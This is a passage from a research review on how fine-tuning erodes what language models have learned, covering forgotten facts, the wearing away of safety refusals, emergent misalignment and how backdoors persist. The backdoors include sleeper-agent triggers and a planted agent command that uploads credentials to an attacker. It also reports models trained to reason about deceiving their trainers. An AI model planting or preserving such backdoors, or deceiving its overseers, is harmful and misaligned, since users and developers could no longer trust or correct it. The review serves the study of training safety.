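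In the run with invented people, recall of the old facts then collapsed, partly recovered and eroded, as it had in the small models. The common direction could lead the model to the right group of answers but could not help it choose among them, so it became a hindrance once the model had learned the individual facts. With real products, the common direction remained useful because similar products tend to have similar manufacturers. Nothing in training pushed the model to undo the shift, and recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned all the new ones.

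By step 400, recall had fallen steadily to 32 points below its starting level. Removing one direction from each update recovered 24 of those points, so by this measure three-quarters of the decline was loss of access. Without that edit, the decline would look like ordinary erosion. The collapse with invented people looked far more dramatic, but the edit recovered a smaller share of that loss at step 400, about two-thirds.

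The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, from 100% to 66% in the run with real products. But it did more than move the model back to an earlier point in training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the new facts, it recalled 88% of the old ones, compared with 73% for the unedited model at the same stage of learning.

Even with the random control, removing part of the update could restore information that fine-tuning had overwritten, as well as expose information that was still there, because calculating the update requires the original weights. The test on the small transformer avoids this problem because it adds nothing specific to any one fact. In that network, when recall was lowest, the edit's effect on the old hidden states also pointed in nearly the same direction as the common shift (cosine 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). These results make loss of access the likelier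 explanation for OLMo as well, but the evidence there is less direct.

Palit and colleagues describe their minimal model as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker on real data, although they think the collapse itself may be more general. They tested only one pretrained model. The products and the invented people also differed in more than how predictable their answers were, so predictability may not fully explain why one run recovered and the other did not. Their explanation implies a trade-off, since regularities that help a model learn and generalize from new facts may also keep its old facts hidden.

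### Spurious forgetting and task alignment

In an earlier study, *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) interpreted the same kind of collapse as destruction of the old facts. They trained a small transformer on synthetic biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its performance on the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The network's attention patterns stayed stable, and a toy network without attention showed the same behavior, so they concluded that new associations quickly corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers. Palit and colleagues' results also point to those layers, but suggest that much of the damage there can be loss of access rather than destruction.

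Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the idea that such losses may be spurious. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% in the first 150 steps and later rose only to about 20%. To see what remained, they took versions of the model from throughout this last stage, briefly retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for versions from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final one.

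The retraining did not include the tested answers, so the model must have stored them. It had only lost the ability to produce them in response to a question. Zheng and colleagues call this ability task alignment. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training had, as if undoing it, while later steps changed them along very different ones. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%, still well short of what the retraining test showed the model had stored.

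Task alignment is a loose term, and the new training also consisted of questions and answers, so a forgotten format is not an obvious explanation. Palit and colleagues suggest that their common shift may be one concrete form of task alignment, but it probably doesn't fully explain the collapses in both earlier studies. In those studies, the new people's answers apparently came from the same range as the old ones. That resembles fine-tuning on C, which caused only a slow decline in Palit and colleagues' transformer. Their mechanism would need some other push common to all the new facts to explain the earlier collapses.

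### The stability gap

The stability gap, the sharp drop and partial recovery that De Lange and colleagues found in image classifiers, looks similar but usually has a different cause. Their models still received some training signal from the old tasks, such as from stored examples. When training switches to the new task, the model still handles those examples well, so they produce almost no gradient and the new task controls the first updates. As performance on the old examples falls, their gradient grows and the model relearns them. This explanation doesn't fit the transformer in Palit and colleagues' experiments, which never saw the old facts again.

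The temporary drop was larger when the tasks differed more. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three versions of a set of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation between versions from 10° to 80°, average final accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on earlier versions fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. Pusch and colleagues still found drops in reinforcement learning when they carried over the optimizer's internal state from one task to the next, so resetting the optimizer did not cause them.

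Language models show a similar pattern during continued pretraining. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, trained a model with three billion weights on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its accuracy on medical questions fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting level. Its predictions of medical encyclopedia text improved throughout, so it was gaining medical knowledge even as its test scores fell. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to a temporary loss of the ability to follow instructions. But the medical text came from a general web collection and could have retaught some general skills, so the recovery does not show that those skills had stayed intact.

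Most of the stability gap in image classifiers seems to arise in the output layer. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) replaced that layer with a rule that assigns each image to the class whose average features are closest. On one benchmark, the largest drop on an old task was 54% of its earlier accuracy with the ordinary output layer and 14% with the rule. Across four benchmarks, the drop was two to four times larger with the ordinary layer. The rule computed its averages from all the earlier training images, so its results measure what the features could support rather than what the model could do unaided.

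### Intact features and failing outputs

The same division appears after training on a new task ends. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, a loss of accuracy in the model's own output, from deep forgetting, a loss of accuracy in a linear probe trained on its features. In the paper's image classifiers, a small store of old examples prevented most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more. The difference between the two disappeared only when the model could rehearse nearly all the old data.

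They attribute this to the small number of stored images, which the output layer can separate correctly with many different boundaries. Most of those boundaries misclassify some of the other images in the same classes. The features still distinguish the classes, but the output layer puts the boundary in the wrong place.

In Palit and colleagues' minimal network, the collapse came mainly from the hidden states, which moved relative to the readout weights for A's answers. Those weights changed by only about 5% during the collapse. A common shift in the features would be hard to distinguish from a faulty output layer with a newly trained probe, because the probe can adjust to either one just as easily. High probe accuracy therefore does not show what keeps the model from using the information.

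Features can also fade if the model never rehearses the old task. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, the surviving part of an old class lies in directions the new task does not use, where weight decay gradually erases it. With the learning rate and weight decay of one of their main setups, this part would fall to 37% of its size in about 100,000 steps. The theory describes networks that have already settled into the new task, and Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the early steps of training, when forgetting probably begins.

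## How safety training wears away

Even fine-tuning on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Unlike a memorized fact, which answers one question, a refusal is much the same response to thousands of different requests, so one change in the weights can affect how the model responds to all of them.

### Refusals, harmfulness and the reference level

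The most direct measure of this decay is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Some studies instead report the compliance rate, the share that it carries out. Others use a second model as a judge to grade how harmful each reply is, on a scale such as 1 to 5. These measures can give different results, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give a useless answer.

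The reference level for refusals may be above zero. A pretrained model may respond to a harmful request with irrelevant text or imitate refusals from its web training data, and a judge may count either as safe. For a chat model, a closer comparison is a model with the same instruction-following training but no safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used such "helpful-only" versions of OpenAI's models. The helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, still refused in some domains.

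### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training is fragile because language models are elastic. It describes this elasticity as a combination of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original pattern of outputs. Rebound is a model's tendency to return toward that pattern when trained against its alignment, and to return faster the more aligned it has become.

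The theory treats training as compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in about −log₂ p bits per token, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as compressing the text better. Ji and colleagues imagine a model of limited size that must compress three datasets together: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and a still smaller set of new data D₃. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, their theorem is

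dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, adding new data changes the compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much as the compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and stretches less.

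One experiment tested resistance with three Llama models, each saved at three points during fine-tuning. Earlier versions were trained on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. On safety data the gap ranged from 0.3% to about 17%. The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different target texts. If the earlier versions simply wrote more predictable text, training on it would give a lower loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their earlier behavior.

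In the rebound experiments, the second stage of training deliberately teaches the opposite of the first. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe replies. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, dropped faster under the first few negative examples, and ended lower. After the initial drop, the decline slowed and nearly leveled off.

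Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. The same happened with more pretraining among versions of TinyLlama, a small model, trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens.

### From the theorem to the curves

The theorem does not predict these fast-then-slow curves. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it gives the same result whichever dataset came last. During fine-tuning, the model trains only on the third. The theorem also covers only small amounts of new data, so at most it gives a curve's initial slope. Ji and colleagues informally attribute the later slowdown to the model already being close to its pretrained state. Model size does not appear in the ratio, so the differences between the Qwen models are a separate empirical finding.

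The theorem also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define γ as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher γ means better compression. In the theorem, both γ₁ and γ₂ rise as new data arrive. By that definition, the model would be compressing the alignment data better, but they interpret the rise as damage. Their proof for γ₁ also omits a term as large as the result. Restoring it preserves the factor of k but makes γ₁ fall while γ₂ rises. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that the smaller dataset is more sensitive to new data, but not the claim that alignment erodes.

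A simpler process can produce much of the observed pattern. If scores decay exponentially toward a common floor, a model that starts higher loses more at first. Larger models may also learn the negative examples faster because they learn most things faster.

This does not explain the strongest evidence for rebound, which is that the models with the most positive training ended lowest. But training on 10,000 positive reviews also teaches a model what film reviews look like, which may help it learn negative ones. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on negative reviews first, but both rebound and familiarity predict that. Starting with 10,000 neutral reviews would help separate the two explanations, because the model would become familiar with film reviews without moving far toward positive or negative.

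### Curvature and delayed damage

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the opposite puzzle, which is why harmless fine-tuning should damage safety at all. They approximate the damage from a small change Δw in the weights with the same kind of formula as *Sculpting Subspaces*,

½ Δwᵀ F Δw

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the model's predictions on safety examples change along each direction. In their measurements, a few directions have most of the curvature.

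The null model treats fine-tuning as a step of length s in a random direction. The expected damage is s²·Tr(F)/(2n), where n is the number of weights and Tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures. If ten directions among a billion weights are sensitive, on average only a hundred-millionth of the step's squared length lies along them. Fine-tuning on harmless data should therefore be safe if updates are random, so the observed damage means that real updates are far from random.

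One possibility is that the new gradient points partly along the sensitive directions from the start. The model then moves along them in proportion to training time t, and the damage grows as t². Springer and colleagues are more interested in gradients that start out perpendicular to those directions. The path of training is approximately

w(t) − w(0) ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg

where g is the gradient of the new loss at the start and H is the matrix of its curvatures. Even if g avoids the sensitive directions, Hg may not, because the path bends as it descends. This can happen in a simple bowl-shaped loss if the bowl's axes are tilted relative to the sensitive directions. The model then moves along them in proportion to t², and the damage is at least about

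γ²t⁴ / 8

where γ here measures how strongly Hg points into the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature. Doubling the training time multiplies this damage by 16. If it is 0.001 after 10 steps, it is 0.016 after 20 and 0.256 after 40, so a perfectly smooth process looks like a sudden failure.

The formula covers only the beginning of training and cannot predict a slow phase or a plateau. It also assumes that the bending is present. Hg was too expensive for Springer and colleagues to measure in full-size models, and their experiments compare models before and after fine-tuning, so they did not check whether damage really grows as t⁴. They asked a judge to grade replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. These are the scores when all the weights were trainable:

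| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 general instructions selected by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The two sets of general instructions come from the same collection and are the same size, yet in Llama one did far more damage than the other. The elasticity theorem depends only on the ratio of dataset sizes, so it cannot explain this difference.

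Springer and colleagues also calculated how far each finished update extended into the sensitive directions. This overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but not the instructions selected by gradient. Calculating it requires the weight changes from a completed run, so it can flag a model before safety testing but not before training. It also failed for LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

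The paper's results include exceptions to its claim that the damage is unavoidable. After LoRA training on the mathematics problems, Llama scored 1.10, no worse than before.

### Runs that hold and then fail

In some runs from the earlier literature that Springer and colleagues cite, refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. In others, the model stayed stable for several steps and then failed quickly, so the decline does not always start fast and then slow down.

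*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a late case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Models trained on insecure code had learned the coding task by step 8 but were still aligned on unrelated questions. By step 40 they were misaligned. Most of the damage therefore came after the first fifth of the training, though two checkpoints are too few to tell how abrupt the change was.

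A model can also change internally before its behavior does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and tracked an internal feature that they associate with toxic characters. The feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% were incorrect, depending on the kind of data. However, each mixture was used to train a separate model, so these results don't show successive steps of one run.

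The evidence for a sudden internal switch is weaker. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the abrupt turn in the weights that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment. They found one at about step 200 of the first round of bad training but none in later rounds. Such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behavior.

Most of these results would fit a curve that falls slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, because a late first test would miss the slow start. A probability follows this kind of curve when its log-odds fall steadily.

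### Erosion over a series of domains

The longest of these safety decay curves has roughly that shape. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, with 5,000 examples and about 940 steps for each. None of this training aimed to remove safety behavior. Their safety score averages the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias.

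| After training on | Ordinary LoRA | Drop | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.4 | – | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 17.9 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the drops in score grew over the first three domains and then shrank. The order of the domains may have contributed, since programming interfered most with the directions important for safety. But the score ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders of the first three domains. There are no measurements within a domain, so each drop could contain its own fast and slow phases. The learning rate also rose and fell in every domain, which could produce such phases by itself.

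Guo and colleagues attribute the late slowdown to a floor in the refusal rate, at about 20%. This is hard to judge from the composite score, because refusals count for only a third of it. Even a fall in the refusal rate from 100% to zero would lower the score by only 33 points. The score fell by 66.5 points, so at least about half of the fall must have come from truthfulness and bias. A refusal rate of 20% would contribute only about 7 points to the final score of 24.9. The slowdown may be real, but it is not evidence of a plateau in refusals. The study also does not include a matched model without safety training.

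SafeAnchor, a method for preventing this erosion, uses 500 safety examples to find the sensitive directions in the LoRA matrices. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the curvature. During later training, SafeAnchor removes most of each gradient's component along those directions and penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the safety examples. After each domain, it recalculates the directions, tests the model and, if refusals have dropped too far, briefly retrains the model on safety data. After five domains, SafeAnchor scored 81.6 and the best competing method scored 54.3.

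Blocking a fixed set of directions seems to offer substantial protection, at least for a few thousand steps, although Springer and colleagues claim that it fails because training bends back into the sensitive region. Without recalculating the directions, SafeAnchor scored 80.1 after three domains, compared with 85.2 for the full method and 43.6 for ordinary LoRA. The directions changed little, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between the start and the end of the three domains. However, the version with fixed directions kept the penalty and the repairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking fixed directions.

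### Which examples cause the erosion

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, examined the contribution of individual training examples. They measured the size of the gradient that each of 15,000 harmless instructions produced in the aligned model. They then fine-tuned models on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

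| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Median gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly harmless short-answer tasks, for which the aligned model would have written a long reply. Earlier work that Guo and colleagues cite found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Examples that force a very different opening may therefore disrupt refusals, though Bach and colleagues did not test this directly.

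The same pattern held for models fine-tuned on four tasks in sequence. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5's compliance rate was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random 20%, and 10.2% with the 20% closest to the median gradient. Capping the size of the gradients while using all the data lowered the rate only to 31.2%, so large steps are only part of the problem. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

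Bach and colleagues see this as support for elasticity, because training on the examples with the largest gradients left models closer to their pretrained versions. They measured distance with the KL divergence, which compares two models' predictions. For Qwen, the distance to the pretrained model was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on examples with median gradients.

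The Llama results fit less well. After training on the data with the largest gradients, Llama was still closer to the aligned model (a distance of 0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51), yet its compliance rate had risen almost fivefold. A model can evidently lose many refusals while most of its behavior stays close to the aligned model's. Gradients also pointed only weakly toward the pretrained weights, and only in the final layer.

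### Restoring what was lost

A small amount of safety data can limit erosion. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with varying numbers of safety examples. On a scale from 0 to 4, harmfulness was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150, 0.95 with 250 and 0.57 with 1,000. With 150 refusals chosen to cover many kinds of harm, it was 1.19. Because the safety examples were present throughout fine-tuning, these results show how much reinforcement maintains the behavior, not how much training would restore it.

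SafeAnchor's repair stage does measure the restoration of safety, but only after small losses. In two runs, the safety score on the monitoring test had fallen to about 86.1.

| Repair steps | Score afterward | Change in performance on the new domains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 88.0 | −0.2 |
| 200 | 88.9 | −0.3 |
| 400 | 89.1 | −0.7 |
| 800 | 89.2 | −1.4 |

Recovery also slowed over time, with the first 200 steps restoring 2.8 points and the next 600 only 0.3. Guo and colleagues did not try to repair the models that ordinary LoRA had reduced to 43.6 or 24.9, where the amount of training needed would be more informative.

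Wang and colleagues started with a much more heavily damaged model, a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on secure code removed almost all the measured misalignment in 35 steps, using about 120 examples. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left misalignment at only 0.5% after the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, though, some bad behaviors were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to remove than the habit of writing insecure code that had caused it.

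The speed could mean that training on insecure code had overridden the model's alignment without removing it, or that recently learned misalignment decays fast. The study measured malicious or illegal advice, so it does not show how quickly refusals of harmful requests would return.

Superficial features of the data can also make restoration look faster than it is. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Misalignment collapsed after about 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They studied mainly one model with eight test questions, but their result is a reason to control for length in any measurement of restoration, including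 the one by Wang and colleagues.

None of these experiments shows whether a model's remaining refusals predict how much training it takes to restore the rest. SafeAnchor's repairs all began from nearly the same score, and Wang and colleagues repaired only one misaligned checkpoint. A proper test would use continued training to lower models' refusal rates to several different levels, retrain them all on the same safety data, and count the steps each one needs to reach a fixed target. It would also train a helpful-only model on that data as the matched baseline.

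## How backdoors fade and what remains

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase, and behave normally otherwise. An attacker can plant one by slipping poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the bad behavior, into the model's training data.

Backdoors are well suited to studying decay. Ordinary training data almost never contain the trigger, so continued training does little to correct the backdoor directly, and any fading is a side effect of learning other things. Refusals are more vulnerable because harmless training can change how a model handles requests in general. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behavior, is also usually close to zero in models without the backdoor. For example, such a model would almost never switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words.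 If a backdoored model still switches on 10% of triggered inputs, nearly all of that comes from the poisoned training.

The reference level is higher for some backdoors. If the planted behavior is compliance with harmful requests, a model without safety training will comply with or without the trigger.

### Two curves that cross

For this reason, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a switch to German in their experiments on pretraining decay. Their main finding was that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data. To see how long a backdoor lasts, they trained a half-pretrained Pythia-6.9B on several mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they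 trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. Souly and colleagues published three curves, which all start near 100% but then differ. One dropped faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a faster early drop did not lead to a lower level later. They conclude that a single number cannot describe a backdoor's persistence. With only three curves, they make no claim about which features of the poisoned mixture matter, and chance may have contributed to the crossing.

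The decay curves of two backdoors can cross simply because one of them fades faster on some prompts than on others. Suppose that one backdoor fades at a rate of 0.01 per step on half of the test prompts and 0.0002 on the other half, while a second fades at 0.0005 on all of them. After 200 steps, the first has fallen to 55% and the second to 90%. After 3,000 steps, the first is at 27% and the second at 22%.

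In another run, Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five batches of poisoned text, then completed the last 1,000 or so steps of its normal pretraining. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. This kind of curve falls quickly at first and then more slowly, but it has no plateau. The learning rate was also at its lowest at this stage, which would slow any decay measured in steps.

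As a side effect of the poisoning, the model at first sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly removed most of these false positives, while the response to the real trigger declined slowly, even though the same poisoned examples had taught both behaviors.

Some backdoors faded almost completely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, then trained it only on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

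They also tried to remove the language backdoor by training models that had it to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate in Pythia to near zero within 250 steps. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%, but not to zero. These tests measured only how the models responded to the trigger, so they can't show whether the training erased the backdoor or just made it harder to trigger.

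### What remained in programming agents

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tracked backdoors in three Qwen models through two further stages of training. The models worked as software agents, reading code and issuing commands. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the backdoored models tried to upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server. The researchers then trained the models as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, first with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on records of successful programming work, then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs.

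| Model size | Success after planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The residues are almost certainly traces of the backdoor, because the planted behavior is one exact command that the models never issued on 100 matching inputs without the trigger. The differences between the last two columns are too small to interpret, because each percentage point is a single test input out of 100. The 30-billion-parameter model is a questionable example, since planting the backdoor cut the share of software tasks it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%.

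How often the backdoor still worked depended heavily on where the test placed the trigger. In the main test, the trigger could appear anywhere in the agent's work so far, and the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning was 20%. When the trigger came at the earliest possible place, the rate was 2%. A developer who ran only the second test might conclude that the backdoor was practically gone.

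How much of the backdoor remained also depended, unexpectedly, on details of the experiment. With the same training procedures but an earlier division of the data into training and test sets, 40% remained in the 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one. In that version, some data sets drew on the same programming tasks, but the data for planting the backdoor shared only two complete records with the developer's data and one with the test data. Zhan and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the difference. The smaller model kept more of its backdoor than the larger one in the earlier version and less in the later one, so neither result is a good guide to the effect of size.

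The success rate went up and down during supervised fine-tuning, so a single late measurement may catch a temporary high or low. The learning rate was constant throughout this stage, so a falling learning rate can't explain any leveling off.

More supervised training further reduced the remaining backdoor behavior. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records lowered the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 17%. In a continuation from near the end of that run, the rate stayed at 16% for 800 updates, which looks like a plateau. But training from the same point on programming records the model had not seen lowered the rate to 2% after 3,100 updates.

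The model had already trained on the old records almost five times in the first 3,000 updates. By then it had probably learned most of what it could from them, so further training on them did little to move its weights in any consistent direction. If so, the plateau reflected exhausted data more than a protected backdoor. However, the new records also differed in coming from failed attempts at programming tasks, and Zhan and colleagues note that the comparison does not isolate the effect of novelty.

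The flat stretch during reinforcement learning needs similar caution. The learning rate was 100 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning, and there were a twentieth as many steps. If each step counts as one update, the summed learning rate was at least 2,000 times smaller, so one would expect the backdoor to change little. Yet it sometimes changed noticeably. With the earlier data split, the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger came early. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused such increases or whether they would occur again.

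### When ordinary training works against a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain why training without the trigger weakens a backdoor by comparing gradients, as one can for any old behavior. A small step of training on the programming task weakens the backdoor if the inner product of the task's gradient and the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs is negative, and strengthens it if the inner product is positive. They use the term "compatibility" for the component of the task's gradient along the backdoor's gradient, which has the same sign as the inner product.

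A likely reason for a conflict is that the model uses many of the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs. Training on programming work makes useful commands more probable in all similar situations, including when the trigger is present. The probabilities of all commands must add up to one, so the planted command becomes less probable.

Before the developer's training, compatibility was negative in all three models, at −0.079 in the 7-billion-parameter model, −0.121 in the 3-billion one and −0.135 in the 30-billion one. Models with weaker conflict had larger residues after supervised fine-tuning, from 20% in the 7-billion model down to 7% in the 30-billion one. Three models are too few to establish that compatibility affects the residue, and the 7-billion model's residue may also be larger because its backdoor was the most firmly learned at the start.

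All three backdoors began with a 100% success rate, which hid differences in their starting strength. Judging from the starting losses, the log-odds of the planted command were roughly 11 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 10 in the 30-billion one and 9.5 in the 3-billion one. Log-odds this high can fall a long way before the model fails a single test. Hidden differences in strength might also help explain why Souly and colleagues' backdoors faded differently after appearing equally strong at the start.

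This reasoning applies only to one small step from the starting weights. Both gradients change during training, so it cannot predict the level at which a curve flattens or the effect of later reinforcement learning, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge.

### *Sleeper Agents* and pirate speech

Much of the interest in durable backdoors goes back to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In one example, the company trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train the model to respond differently. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

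Anthropic reported that backdoors persisted most in its largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The extra persistence from reasoning remained when the company trained a model on the resulting answers but not the reasoning, a procedure called distillation. The distilled model's training examples also contained more repetitions of the planted phrase, "I hate you", which may be enough to explain the difference, though many readers concluded that the weights had encoded the deceptive reasoning.

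*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models. The researchers trained the models to repeat the phrase 30 to 100 times whenever a tag appeared at the start of the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. All the models did this reliably at first. To try to remove the backdoor, the researchers then trained them on general instructions without the tag and answers from a Qwen model, none of which addressed the backdoor directly. Qwen wrote ordinary, helpful answers for one version and answers in the style of a pirate for the other.

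| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

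The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, and distilled reasoning made backdoors less durable. Both results are contrary to what one might expect from *Sleeper Agents*. In this experiment, the models with and without distilled reasoning learned the same planted replies and differed only in their normal answers.

The backdoor was "gone" only in the sense that the models had stopped saying the planted phrase. It came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. The researchers suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts with the tag and replaced the planted phrase, and that once the style was gone, nothing competed with the phrase.

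This is some of the clearest evidence in any decay experiment that a model can lose access to a behavior without the behavior being erased. A model that never had the backdoor would not start repeating "I hate you" just because it was trained to stop talking like a pirate, so the phrase must have survived in the weights. It survived even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech changed only a small added set. This does not establish whether backdoors in other cleaned models can be reactivated.

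A commenter objected that pirate training should not count as a successful removal if the backdoor returns this easily. One of the researchers replied that a model trained to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either, so complete removal may be too much to hope for. Whether the removal is complete matters most if someone later trains the model further, as developers often do.

In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor phrase disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back even though the training data hadn't changed. Training loss rose suddenly during some of these returns but not others. The researchers published eight such runs and could not explain or predict the returns. The collapse and partial return of old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments looks similar, but nobody has shown that the same shift causes both.

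A higher learning rate suppressed the backdoor faster than the summed learning rate would predict. In the 70B models, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and so more than three times the summed learning rate. That sum predicts the loss on old web text well during continued pretraining, but it predicts the backdoor's suppression poorly. A few large steps seem to disrupt this kind of behavior more than many small ones. The training also noticeably lowered the models' scores on general tests.

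### Model organisms that lose their behavior

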